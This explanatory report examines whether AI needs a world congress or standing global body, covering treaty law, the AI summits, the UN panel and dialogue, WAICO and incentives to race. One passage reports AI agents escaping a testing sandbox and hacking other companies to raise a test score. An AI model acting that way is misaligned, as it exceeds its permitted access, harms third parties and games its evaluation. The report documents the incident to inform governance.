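# Does AI need a World Congress? The arguments for and against a global forum to govern it

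## What is a world forum for AI?

A world forum for artificial intelligence (AI) is a body or recurring meeting, open to all countries, that deals with how to govern AI. Governments, campaigners, scientists and some heads of AI companies have called for one in various forms. Parts of it already exist. The United Nations holds a dialogue on AI among its members, a series of international summits has run since 2023, and in July 2026 China and 28 other countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. People disagree about whether AI needs something more, such as a world congress, a large assembly of delegates who would decide how to govern it.

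Most of the concern is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. At the end of 2026, these systems write software, reason through scientific problems and work as agents, carrying out long tasks step by step with little supervision. *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the US Treasury runs a clearing house for software vulnerabilities that uses these systems to help protect critical infrastructure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but also lists the risks of people losing control of AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption. A few companies do the leading work. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the American frontier as largely a contest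 between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In China, by contrast, dozens of companies build competitive models, including a food-delivery firm.

The effects reach beyond those two countries. A model trained in Silicon Valley can be in use in Nairobi within seconds, as the legal scholar Jianyun Huang points out in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026). *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that a state's rules may fail to protect even its own people, because misuse and accidents elsewhere will reach them. It adds that governments may hold back from regulating for fear of falling behind a rival.

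### Four forms

People who argue about a world forum for AI often mean different things by it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has proposed what Görgen describes as a Washington-led international forum that would set global standards and make access to the technology conditional on following them. A yearly conference of speeches and pledges could also fairly be called a forum, but it has little in common with Altman's proposal. This section distinguishes four forms.

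A one-off congress meets, settles a particular matter and disbands. The United Nations held one in Vienna to write down the law of treaties, in two sessions of several weeks each between March 1968 and May 1969. The delegates adopted the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which still sets the rules for how states make treaties.

A recurring summit brings the same governments together at intervals. The best-known example is the yearly climate conference, or COP, short for "conference of the parties" to the UN's climate treaty. Other summits, such as the G7 and the G20, are not based on a treaty. The literature review *International AI Institutions* classifies these two as informal organisations, loose coalitions of states that can often move faster than formal ones because their members already agree on much.

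A standing body has a permanent staff, headquarters and budget, so its work continues between meetings. The World Health Organization is an example. Its members created it through a founding document, and its officials collect data and issue advice all year.

A treaty backed by an agency goes further, since the agency's staff check whether states keep their promises. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this for nuclear material. Its inspectors visit sites, compare facilities with their declared designs and take environmental samples.

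One form can lead to another. A congress might draft a treaty, the treaty might set up an agency, and the parties might then meet every year to supervise it. Someone who calls for a congress may really want the agency, and an objection to the agency may not apply to the congress.

### Four jobs

The other half of the question is what such a body would do.

A world forum for AI might share evidence, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does when its scientists assess the research on warming. The panel's motto is to be "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". It aims to give governments a common set of facts and leaves them to decide what to do.

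A world forum for AI might be a place for governments to deliberate, where they look for compromises between their interests and sometimes agree on informal norms. These norms carry some weight even though no one can enforce them.

A world forum for AI might make rules, as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) does for air travel. Nearly every country follows ICAO's standards, even though a state that departs from one only has to notify ICAO of the difference. Huang attributes this habit of compliance to the visibility of those notices. Compliance may be easier to achieve in aviation than in AI, however, because an airline gains little from flying to a country whose rules do not fit its own.

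Or it might check whether states keep the rules and, as a separate task, enforce those rules by penalizing states that break them. The World Trade Organization, for instance, has a binding system for settling disputes between its members.

*International AI Institutions* sorts the proposals it reviews into seven models. Three of them (responding to emergencies, doing joint research, and distributing the benefits of AI) fall outside the four jobs listed here. States could pursue any of the three through a crisis team, a shared laboratory or a fund without first agreeing on how to govern AI. These models may still matter as inducements, because a country might accept rules in exchange for access to the technology.

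Ho and colleagues surveyed the field in 2023 and found several organisations working on a shared view of AI's opportunities and risks, and some early standard-setting, but little oversight or certification. The nearest thing to international control was the American, Japanese and Dutch export restrictions on chips and chip-making equipment, which those states imposed on China without its agreement.

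For each job, the table shows what each form can usually do, though a particular body may do better or worse.

| Form | Share evidence | Deliberate | Make rules | Check and enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off congress (Vienna, 1968–69) | Once, and the evidence then ages | Yes | Yes, by adopting a treaty text that states may later join | No; no staff remain to do it |
| Recurring summit (climate COPs) | Partly, through reports prepared for each meeting | Yes | Mostly pledges, unless a treaty lies beneath | Mostly peer pressure |
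| Standing body (World Health Organization) | Yes, continuously | Yes | Mostly advice and standards; binding rules where its founding document allows | Limited; it relies mainly on what members report |
| Treaty with an agency (IAEA) | Yes, including what inspectors find | Partly, in its governing bodies | Yes, within the limits of the treaty | Checks directly; penalties depend largely on other states |

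The bottom row is not necessarily the best one. Judit Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* compares four bodies, including the IAEA and the World Trade Organization, and concludes that there are often trade-offs between legitimacy, flexibility and enforceability. Quick, adaptable organisations tend to lack enforcement powers, while those that have them often become politicised and slow. Four cases are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern is plausible because governments will scrutinise a body more closely if it can punish them.

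### How a treaty comes to bind a state

Some legal duties between states come from custom and need no signed text. A document that states agree to creates legal duties between them only if it is a treaty. That depends on whether they intended to bind themselves in law or only to make a political commitment, and the document's title hardly matters. A hundred states can therefore sign a summit declaration without being legally bound by it.

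States first negotiate the text of a treaty. At an international conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt the text, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. Adoption only fixes the wording, so even a state that voted in favour can still decide not to join.

States then sign the treaty. In most treaties among many states, signing shows that a state intends to join but does not yet oblige it to carry out the treaty's terms. Until the state ratifies the treaty or makes clear that it will not, it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

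A state binds itself to a treaty it has signed by ratifying it. After signing, the government has time to win approval at home and pass any laws it needs, generally with no deadline. To complete ratification, it must deposit a formal document with the treaty's official keeper, often the UN Secretary-General. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) warns that people often confuse ratification with a vote in the national parliament, which does not complete it. A state that never signed can usually join later in a single step called accession.

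Even then the treaty may not be in force. Its text sets the conditions for taking effect, and negotiators can make them easy or hard to meet. The founding treaty of the International Criminal Court needed 60 ratifications, from any states. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by all 44 states on a list, so any one of them can block it, and thirty years later it is still not in force. Even the Vienna Convention, a fairly technical document, took more than ten years to enter into force, from May 1969 to January 1980. That pace is discouraging for a technology that changes within months, though states can agree to apply a treaty provisionally while they wait for the ratifications.

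Once a treaty is in force for a state, that state must perform it in good faith and cannot use its own national law as an excuse for failing to do so. States that have not joined have no duties under the treaty, though a rule first written in a treaty can later bind them as customary international law. If a hundred countries ratified a treaty on frontier AI but the United States and China did not, it would not bind the two countries where most of the leading developers work. A treaty of this kind also does not bind companies directly, so each government has to pass and apply its own laws. That may be hard where, as Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power*, private laboratories increasingly rival nation-states in power and reach.

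States can also leave. Many treaties have a withdrawal clause, sometimes with only a few months' notice. Without such a clause, a state may withdraw only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. A state may also suspend a treaty for itself if another party's serious breach radically changes the position of all the rest. This would probably apply to an agreement to hold back AI development, because one country's secret effort would change the situation of every country that had stopped.

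### Pause, slowdown, compute and verification

A pause is an agreed halt to building AI systems above a stated level, for a fixed time or until certain conditions are met. The best-known call for one came in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, asked developers to stop work on systems beyond GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. More than thirty thousand people signed its letter, which started a debate but produced no regulation.

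A slowdown reduces the pace of frontier development without stopping it. Amodei argues for a slowdown so that work on preventing harm has time to catch up, and expects that progress "will still seem fast". Eli Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, quotes Amodei's view that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable" in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland takes nearly the opposite view and wants a pause as soon as possible, to allow time to negotiate an international slowdown. Their disagreement depends largely on how long safety will take. If it takes many years, no country has a long enough lead to slow down alone.

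Either policy must define which systems it covers, usually by compute, the number of operations (FLOP, for "floating-point operations") used to train or run an AI system. Regulators favor compute because it depends on chips, which are physical objects, whereas ideas and data are easy to copy. But compute is an imperfect measure of danger. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a system that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years, and many more people could build it. Control over chips also has gaps. The Chinese delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips, according to Gul, so American export rules could not restrict the hardware.

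Verification is how the parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. For AI, it could include audits, tests of finished models, licences, and monitoring of chips and data centres. Some of these methods are much more intrusive than others. Ho and colleagues expect adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be highly difficult, but they do not rule it out, since rival powers might share an interest in safe systems.

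### Three tests

Even if AI is dangerous or its effects cross borders, it may not need a world forum. *International AI Institutions* describes several ways to govern AI without founding a new institution. A country with a large market can set domestic rules that also influence conduct abroad. Governments can apply existing international law or give the work to an existing agency. The review notes that states have recently tended to prefer extending existing arrangements to creating new institutions. Anyone arguing for a world forum has to show why these approaches would be inadequate, and there are three tests for such an argument.

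As long as nearly all frontier AI work happens in two countries, an agreement between their governments might cover most of it. The case for a worldwide body therefore needs another reason, perhaps that the ability to build these systems will spread, or that the people who bear the consequences should have a say.

A world forum for AI may not need to be permanent, since a congress can write rules and then disband. A permanent staff and building are worth paying for if the rules will need frequent revision or if someone has to keep checking that they are followed.

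Whether a world forum needs the power to bind its members depends on its purpose. Scientists can share evidence and diplomats can hold talks without it. A pause in AI development is harder to leave to goodwill, because each party gives up an advantage on the understanding that its rivals will do the same. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and heavier duties may well mean fewer members, so a forum with binding power could be harder to make worldwide.

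## What do the world's existing AI meetings and bodies do?

Governments have three main places to discuss AI: the AI summits, the United Nations and, once it starts work, WAICO. Before the summits began or the UN set up its present AI bodies, a private group tried to hold a world congress on AI in Prague. None of these four efforts has yet legally required a country to limit AI.

### The AI summit series

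Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Seoul followed in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, and the next summit is due in Geneva in 2027. The series has no treaty or permanent staff. Each host sets the agenda, and governments then choose whether to sign a declaration, which is not legally binding.

At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration, including the United States and China. They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to study the risks together. They also backed a scientific report on AI safety, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The *International AI Safety Report* has been the most durable product of the summit series, with a first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026.

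A smaller group of governments and leading companies also agreed at Bletchley that governments should help test new models before release. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to do the testing, but the companies were slow to cooperate. In April 2024, Politico reported that several leading developers had still not given the institute early access. By the end of that year, the British institute and its American counterpart had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) now does this work in the United States. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, but announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI only in May 2026. The companies have kept their promise partly and late, through agreements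 with national agencies that the summits do not supervise.

The most specific pledges came from the Seoul summit. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, defining the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below that level. METR, a research group that tests frontier models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline. About eight of the twenty signatories had therefore missed it.

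In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind, which did publish a framework, of having broken the commitments months earlier by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without a full safety report. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. The summits have no procedure for settling such disputes. The promise to hold back a dangerous model is even harder to check, because each company sets its own threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it.

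Ten countries and the European Union agreed in Seoul to link their AI safety institutes in a network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

The two later summits focused more on access to AI and economic development. In Paris about sixty countries signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain did not. The statement contained no new pledge on dangerous capabilities. At the summit, governments, foundations and companies also launched Current AI, a foundation for public-interest projects with $400 million in initial funding. In New Delhi about ninety countries and international organisations, this time including the United States, endorsed a declaration. Its measures are voluntary and include a charter on spreading access to AI and a collection of AI uses that countries can copy. Leading developers pledged to publish aggregated data on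 how people use their systems and to test those systems in more languages.

It is too early to know whether the companies will keep the two New Delhi pledges, neither of which would limit what a developer builds. The number of signatories has roughly tripled since Bletchley, while the later texts are less demanding of frontier companies than the Seoul commitments were. Weaker terms may have been necessary for wider agreement, though a change of host and of government in Washington could also explain them.

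### The United Nations: the Scientific Panel

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which set the terms for two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is where governments and others discuss how to govern AI. Both deal only with civilian AI. The Assembly handles military uses in separate resolutions.

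The Panel has 40 members from every region of the world, who serve in a personal capacity and not as representatives of their governments. Its mandate lasts three years. Each year it must produce a summary report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, a rule the IPCC also follows on climate. The Panel works from existing research rather than testing AI models itself, and it has no authority over the companies that make them.

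The Panel, co-chaired by Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, published its first report on 1 July 2026, five days before the Dialogue opened. According to a summary by Tanner and colleagues, the report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. The report also documents links between severe mental health harms and chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users.

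The Panel finds that the capacity of AI agents to carry out software tasks is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lag behind. This affects the Panel's own usefulness, because at that rate capacity grows between three and eight times from one annual report to the next. The Panel acknowledges that policymakers need evidence, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act on it. Between reports it plans shorter briefs on the environment, child safety and how well different instruments of governance work. These should help, although none is about the fast-changing capabilities of frontier systems.

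The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. This makes the report easier for rival governments to accept, but it also lets them agree with all of it without acting. Interviewed by Kawamori in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, Ressa named the UN as the body that could deal with AI and asked, "Now the question is, will its Member States move?"

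### The United Nations: the Global Dialogue

The Dialogue's mandate is to hold discussions. The programme for its closing session, the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, describes it as a platform for governments and other interested groups to talk about international cooperation, share best practices and hold open and inclusive discussions. Resolution 79/325 gives the Dialogue no power to adopt rules or examine how countries or companies behave. The international lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras (2026) concludes that the UN's current initiatives cannot lead to binding regulation of AI, and finds no discussion at the UN of a treaty to provide it.

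El Salvador's and Estonia's ambassadors to the UN co-chaired the first session, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states could take part, alongside companies, researchers and civil society groups. Over the previous six months, the organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help with the skills, infrastructure and institutions a country needs to use and oversee AI. Most of the other groups put safety first.

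Campaigners usually want a world congress because of the dangers of frontier AI, but many of the governments that would sit in it are more worried about being left behind. Estonia's ambassador, Rein Tammsaar, told Kawamori that developing countries in particular fear falling too far behind to catch up.

Delegates in Geneva discussed four themes: the opportunities and effects of AI, the gap between countries that have it and countries that lack it, safety, and human rights and oversight. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global system of AI governance and proposed a pledge on child safety. He also wanted every AI data centre to run on renewable energy by 2030, and repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons, which lie outside the Dialogue's remit. The Dialogue could not make these proposals binding.

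The session therefore produced no new rules, only a record of views and a second session, set for New York in May 2027. Tanner and colleagues report that policy specialists discussed the results privately on 23 July 2026. Several were broadly positive, and more than one thought the Geneva session had given developing countries their first real chance to shape global AI governance. Others found the debate abstract and the way forward unclear. In the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, a transcript of one plenary, the Salvadoran co-chair called the meeting the beginning of a broad process.

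The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the Dialogue, but the Panel's remit lasts three years. Unless the Assembly extends the Dialogue, the Panel could finish its third annual report with no session left at which to present it.

UN officials do not expect much more from member states soon. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, as calling agreement among 193 states "almost impossible". Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, said at the same summit that binding global frameworks were essentially out of reach in the present political climate. He expected national rules and company policies to spread abroad instead.

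The ITU itself works on technical standards. In March 2025 it adopted a recommendation on how to benchmark foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products. The recommendation's backers are now turning it into a testing system. ITU recommendations are voluntary unless a country writes them into law, but they can still influence companies, since a firm that follows an international standard may find it easier to sell abroad. Stokel-Walker points out that whoever writes the benchmarks helps decide what counts as safe, and that China is better organised for this work than Western countries. A state-backed Chinese academy leads the effort on evaluation.

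In July 2026 the ITU also launched the AI for Good Global Commission, which brings together more than forty heads of state, UN officials and company executives to widen access to AI. It has no regulatory role. Its model is a commission on broadband that the ITU and UNESCO founded in 2010. After 15 years of that commission's advocacy, a quarter of the world's people are still offline.

### WAICO

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025, and representatives of 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Guterres attended the signing and told the conference the next day that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first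 global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

According to Magliveras's article-by-article analysis, the agreement's stated purposes are to develop AI that is available to everyone, widen international cooperation, narrow the gap in access between countries, and address the risks of AI together. Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI and lists its functions. The organisation is to match countries that need AI technology with countries that can supply it, help members build capacity, encourage open-source development, and cooperate with the UN and other organisations. It is also to "align and coordinate" its members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards.

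The last of these functions comes closest to rule-making. Magliveras suggests that WAICO could produce legally binding principles without a new treaty. This is possible, but the functions he lists are to coordinate, promote and share, and none expressly empowers WAICO to bind its members. The list also does not include inspecting data centres, settling disputes or penalising members.

WAICO will have two organs, a Council and a Secretariat. All member states sit on the Council, which makes decisions at plenary sessions and elects its chairperson. The Secretariat carries out the Council's decisions. The Council can also create subsidiary bodies and admit observers. Two-thirds of members must be present for a session to be valid. The Council must first try to reach consensus, and if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can pass a decision.

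With 29 members, a valid session would need at least 20 of them, and 14 votes would carry a decision if all 20 voted. (Magliveras gives 13, which is just short of two-thirds of 20.) Fewer than half the members could therefore decide for the whole organisation, and even fewer if some abstained. Members will more likely settle most questions by consensus, as the agreement intends, which would give any determined member considerable influence.

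WAICO's members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, which sorts countries into classes and has a separate class for the least developed. The Council may also take members' level of development and ability to pay into account. WAICO can earn revenue from its projects and accept donations from governments, international organisations, individuals and companies. The Council must approve each donation, and no donor may distort the organisation's purposes. An AI company could therefore help to fund a body that coordinates rules for AI, and its influence would depend largely on how strictly the Council applies these limits.

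Any state can apply to join WAICO, and a member can leave with at least a year's written notice. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists 37 states that had signed up by August 2026. SESEC counts 16 of them as Asian, including Russia, 13 as African, five as Latin American or Caribbean, and three as European. It cites a Chinese estimate that they hold nearly half of the world's population, though national figures add up to about two-fifths. Most frontier developers work in China and the United States, and only China has joined. Britain, India, Japan and all members of the European Union are also missing from the list.

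By 9 November, the World AI Cooperation Organization had 38 "founding members", according to China's foreign ministry (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, Xinhua, 2026), though most appear only to have signed its founding agreement. Under Article 15, the agreement enters into force after three ratifications. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026), and the foreign ministry described China as the first country to do so. Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November and instructed its foreign ministry to notify China (Sputnik, *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定*, 2026). Acceptance has the same legal effect as ratification once a state formally gives notice of it.

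As of early December 2026, China and Russia are the only states publicly known to have ratified the agreement. It therefore appears to need one more ratification to enter into force, which could happen quickly.

The low threshold could leave WAICO with only three members, two of which would be enough to hold a valid session and decide for the organisation. Magliveras warns that WAICO would then amount to a bilateral arrangement, and that its future would be in doubt if ratifications did not increase substantially. But the low threshold also lets WAICO avoid the long wait to enter into force that the nuclear test-ban treaty has faced.

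WAICO has so far made no rules and run no programmes. In November the Chinese foreign ministry was still describing WAICO's work as preparation, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for developing countries. Governments also ranked this first in their submissions to the Global Dialogue, so WAICO may well attract members whatever they think of China's wider aims. SESEC leaves open whether members will shape WAICO's standards together or in practice adopt Chinese ones.

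### The Prague congress

The International Congress for the Governance of AI (ICGAI) came closest in name to a world congress, and it began years before the other meetings. Its conveners were the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, a New York research and education body, and the World Technology Network. They started planning in early 2018 and held preparatory meetings in New York and Geneva. Prague's city council agreed to help organise the event. The City of Prague's *Prague co-organises ICGAI Congress* announced that up to 450 participants, including politicians, leading scientists and representatives of international institutions, would attend at the National Museum from 16 to 18 April 2020.

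The pandemic stopped the congress about six weeks before it was due to open. World Technology Network's *International Congress for the Governance of Artifical Intelligence (ICGAI)* records that the organisers first moved it to May 2021. They then replaced it with two online events that spring, and the large congress never met. The first event, on 24 March, was about cooperation among AI governance initiatives, and the second, on 19 April, was about including more people in them. Michael Møller, a former UN under-secretary-general, opened the March session, and Carnegie Council (2021) published a transcript of it.

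Even a successful meeting in Prague could not have adopted a treaty, because its participants would have had no authority to negotiate one for their states. The organisers knew this. ICGAI writes on its website that there was "never any illusion" that the congress would govern AI. It adds that any new international mechanism would probably lack enforcement powers at first. The organisers wanted the congress to bring together people already working on the problem and encourage some light coordination.

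It left behind a proposal for a Global Governance Network for AI, which the organisers presented at the March session. They also contributed to UN consultations on an advisory body for AI. The UN appointed that body in 2023. In its final report, the body recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue, both of which now exist. Many others contributed to the consultations, so it is hard to say how much of this is due to the Prague group's work.

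### Forms and jobs

The table places the existing bodies in the scheme of forms and jobs from the previous section.

| Body | Form | Share evidence | Deliberate | Make rules | Check and enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit series | Recurring summit | Yes, through the *International AI Safety Report* | Yes | Voluntary declarations and company pledges | No |
| Scientific Panel | Expert body with a three-year remit | Yes, in annual reports and shorter briefs | Only among its experts | No | No |
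| Global Dialogue | Recurring meeting, with one more session authorised | Receives the Panel's reports | Yes | No | No |
| WAICO | Standing body, not yet operating | Planned, as shared best practice | Planned | Planned coordination of rules and standards; no express power to bind | No |
| Prague congress | One-off congress, replaced by two online events | A little, in 2021 | A little, in 2021 | No | No |

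Evidence-sharing works fairly well, and governments have plenty of places to talk. Two international reports now cover many of the same topics, and participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe thought this overlap was helping different meetings converge on a common list of risks.

No worldwide body makes binding rules for frontier AI. The closest thing to a binding international text is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024. Magliveras found in August 2026 that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed it and none had ratified it. The Panel, the Dialogue and WAICO do not cover military AI, even though some of the most serious dangers may arise there.

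No global body checks whether states and companies keep their promises, and none can penalise those that don't. After the Seoul summit, a private research group counted the companies' safety frameworks, and members of one national parliament complained about a missing report. A few governments test AI models, but only with the companies' consent. In the United States, CAISI has agreements with five developers. The government also asks companies for early access to their models under a June 2026 executive order, which expressly rules out any mandatory licence.

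## Why might AI need a standing world body?

Many people called for worldwide action on AI in 2026. Most wanted governments and companies to coordinate, which could mean a treaty, a shared way of testing models or a hotline between two capitals. A smaller group wants a standing world body, and has to show why coordination without one would fall short.

### Who is asking for what

In his July speech opening the first Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of evaluating their risks, and said humans should make the final decision in justice, healthcare and policing (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, UN text). He did not propose an agency. He went further in his last address to the General Assembly, on 22 September, calling for "responsible pacing"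 of AI and a multilateral framework for managing its risks, with "credible and independent oversight" (*UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*, Reuters report published by KSL). Oversight usually needs someone permanent to carry it out, so this comes closer to proposing a standing body, though the phrase doesn't specify what form it would take. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and his successor may have other priorities.

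Pope Leo XIV addressed AI in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) of 15 May 2026. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, describes it as an appeal to the whole world to regulate AI so that it respects human dignity and serves a just peace. The Pope urged governments, AI builders and civil society not to leave the pivotal decisions to technology elites. His appeal mainly concerns who should decide, and it fits a world congress, a treaty or stronger national laws about equally well.

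In July more than 200 people met at the papal estate at Castel Gandolfo for an assembly on AI and nuclear war. Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026) counts 30 Nobel laureates and laureate organisations among them, and Clarke adds that experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took part. Their Rome Declaration, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), calls for a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI, made possible by shared verification and evaluations. The participants also opposed fully automated self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without human involvement, unless people can monitor and halt it. The only AI treaty they asked for would restrict the use of AI in the command and launch of nuclear weapons. They backed the UN's Scientific Panel and wanted more research and dialogue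 on "new institutional pathways", so they evidently thought the world might need a new institution but had not settled on one.

On 28 July employees of frontier AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* reports that it launched with 1,134 signatures, including those of chief executives and chief scientists. The total later passed 1,300. The employees warned that their companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow too fast for anyone to understand or control. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research before capabilities outstrip control*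 notes that they did not call for a stop or a pause. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague. A treaty or a world body would need such tools, but signing the letter does not imply support for either.

More calls for coordination came during the UN's September meetings. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, reports that 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, who heads the AI company Hugging Face, asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the calls but wants countries to act through national law. He argues that every country should license AI developers, make them liable for serious harm and bar companies that fail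 basic safety requirements from its market.

OpenAI has asked for a standing body more plainly than any of these. In June 2026 it wrote that there should ultimately be an international organisation to help coordinate the leading AI efforts and make it possible to slow frontier development when needed. In another policy statement, the company promised to press for "compatible international approaches" to deciding when development should slow or stop, which governments could adopt without any new organisation. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that the company favoured a body under American leadership with China as a member. The forum that Altman proposed in July would also include independent technical experts, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Access to the technology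 would depend on following the forum's rules, so other countries could join only on terms that Washington had done much to set.

Two academic proposals would give other countries a larger role. Jianyun Huang, writing in Völkerrechtsblog, wants a treaty-based organisation with binding standards. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) proposes an International Artificial Intelligence Agency with more modest powers.

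### Harms that cross borders

Huang argues that no state can effectively regulate AI alone, because the technology operates across borders and most laws apply only within them. Developers can move to the country with the weakest rules, companies that work in several countries face conflicting demands, and some systems fall outside every country's rules. Even a large market may not be able to solve these problems through its own laws. Companies around the world changed their practices because they had to follow EU data-protection law to sell in Europe, but Huang finds that the EU's AI Act has not yet had a comparable influence.

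An accident in July 2026 gives the argument some force. OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The victims had no say in how OpenAI ran its test. An agent on the internet could as easily have attacked a hospital in another country, whose government would have had no say either.

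The argument is stronger for some harms than for others. A cyberattack or an engineered virus can start in one country and spread to any other. But if a bank uses AI to refuse loans unfairly, courts in its own country can usually deal with the bank, wherever the model came from. Huang includes algorithmic discrimination among the reasons for a world organisation, though international cooperation on it is more useful than necessary. Huang also gives no example of a frontier developer that has moved abroad to escape regulation.

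For the most dangerous systems, an agreement between the United States and China might be enough for now, since safeguards applied where a system is built protect people everywhere. Fortune reports that in 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two of its leading models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks. This happened without a world body, but also without other governments, which may not want their people's safety to depend on how the US government sees its own interests. They will have more reason to worry as such systems become cheaper to build and more countries can build them.

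AI changes within months, so its safety rules will need frequent revision, which favours a permanent body over a single congress. The rules would also have to be binding, because a country remains exposed if its neighbour can ignore them. Huang proposes a framework convention, a treaty of general principles to which states add binding protocols as they reach agreement. This is realistic, but binding protection would come last on the questions that divide governments most.

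### Rivals who fear each other

OpenAI wants an international organisation mainly because it considers the incentives of commercial and national competition "hard to escape". Whether a forum could help rivals escape them depends on what each gains by racing. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes this easier to see.

Two rivals, A and B, which could be companies or countries, can each hold back or race. In the table, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented, and only their relative size affects what each rival chooses.

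| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which is what Axios calls the AI companies' position.

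Talk alone does not change A's best choice. Suppose A expects B to hold back with probability p. On average, holding back is then worth 3p to A, and racing is worth 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1. Racing is always better by 1, so A would race even if it trusted B completely. An enforced penalty of more than 1 for racing makes holding back the better choice whatever B does. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the penalty has to be more than 2.

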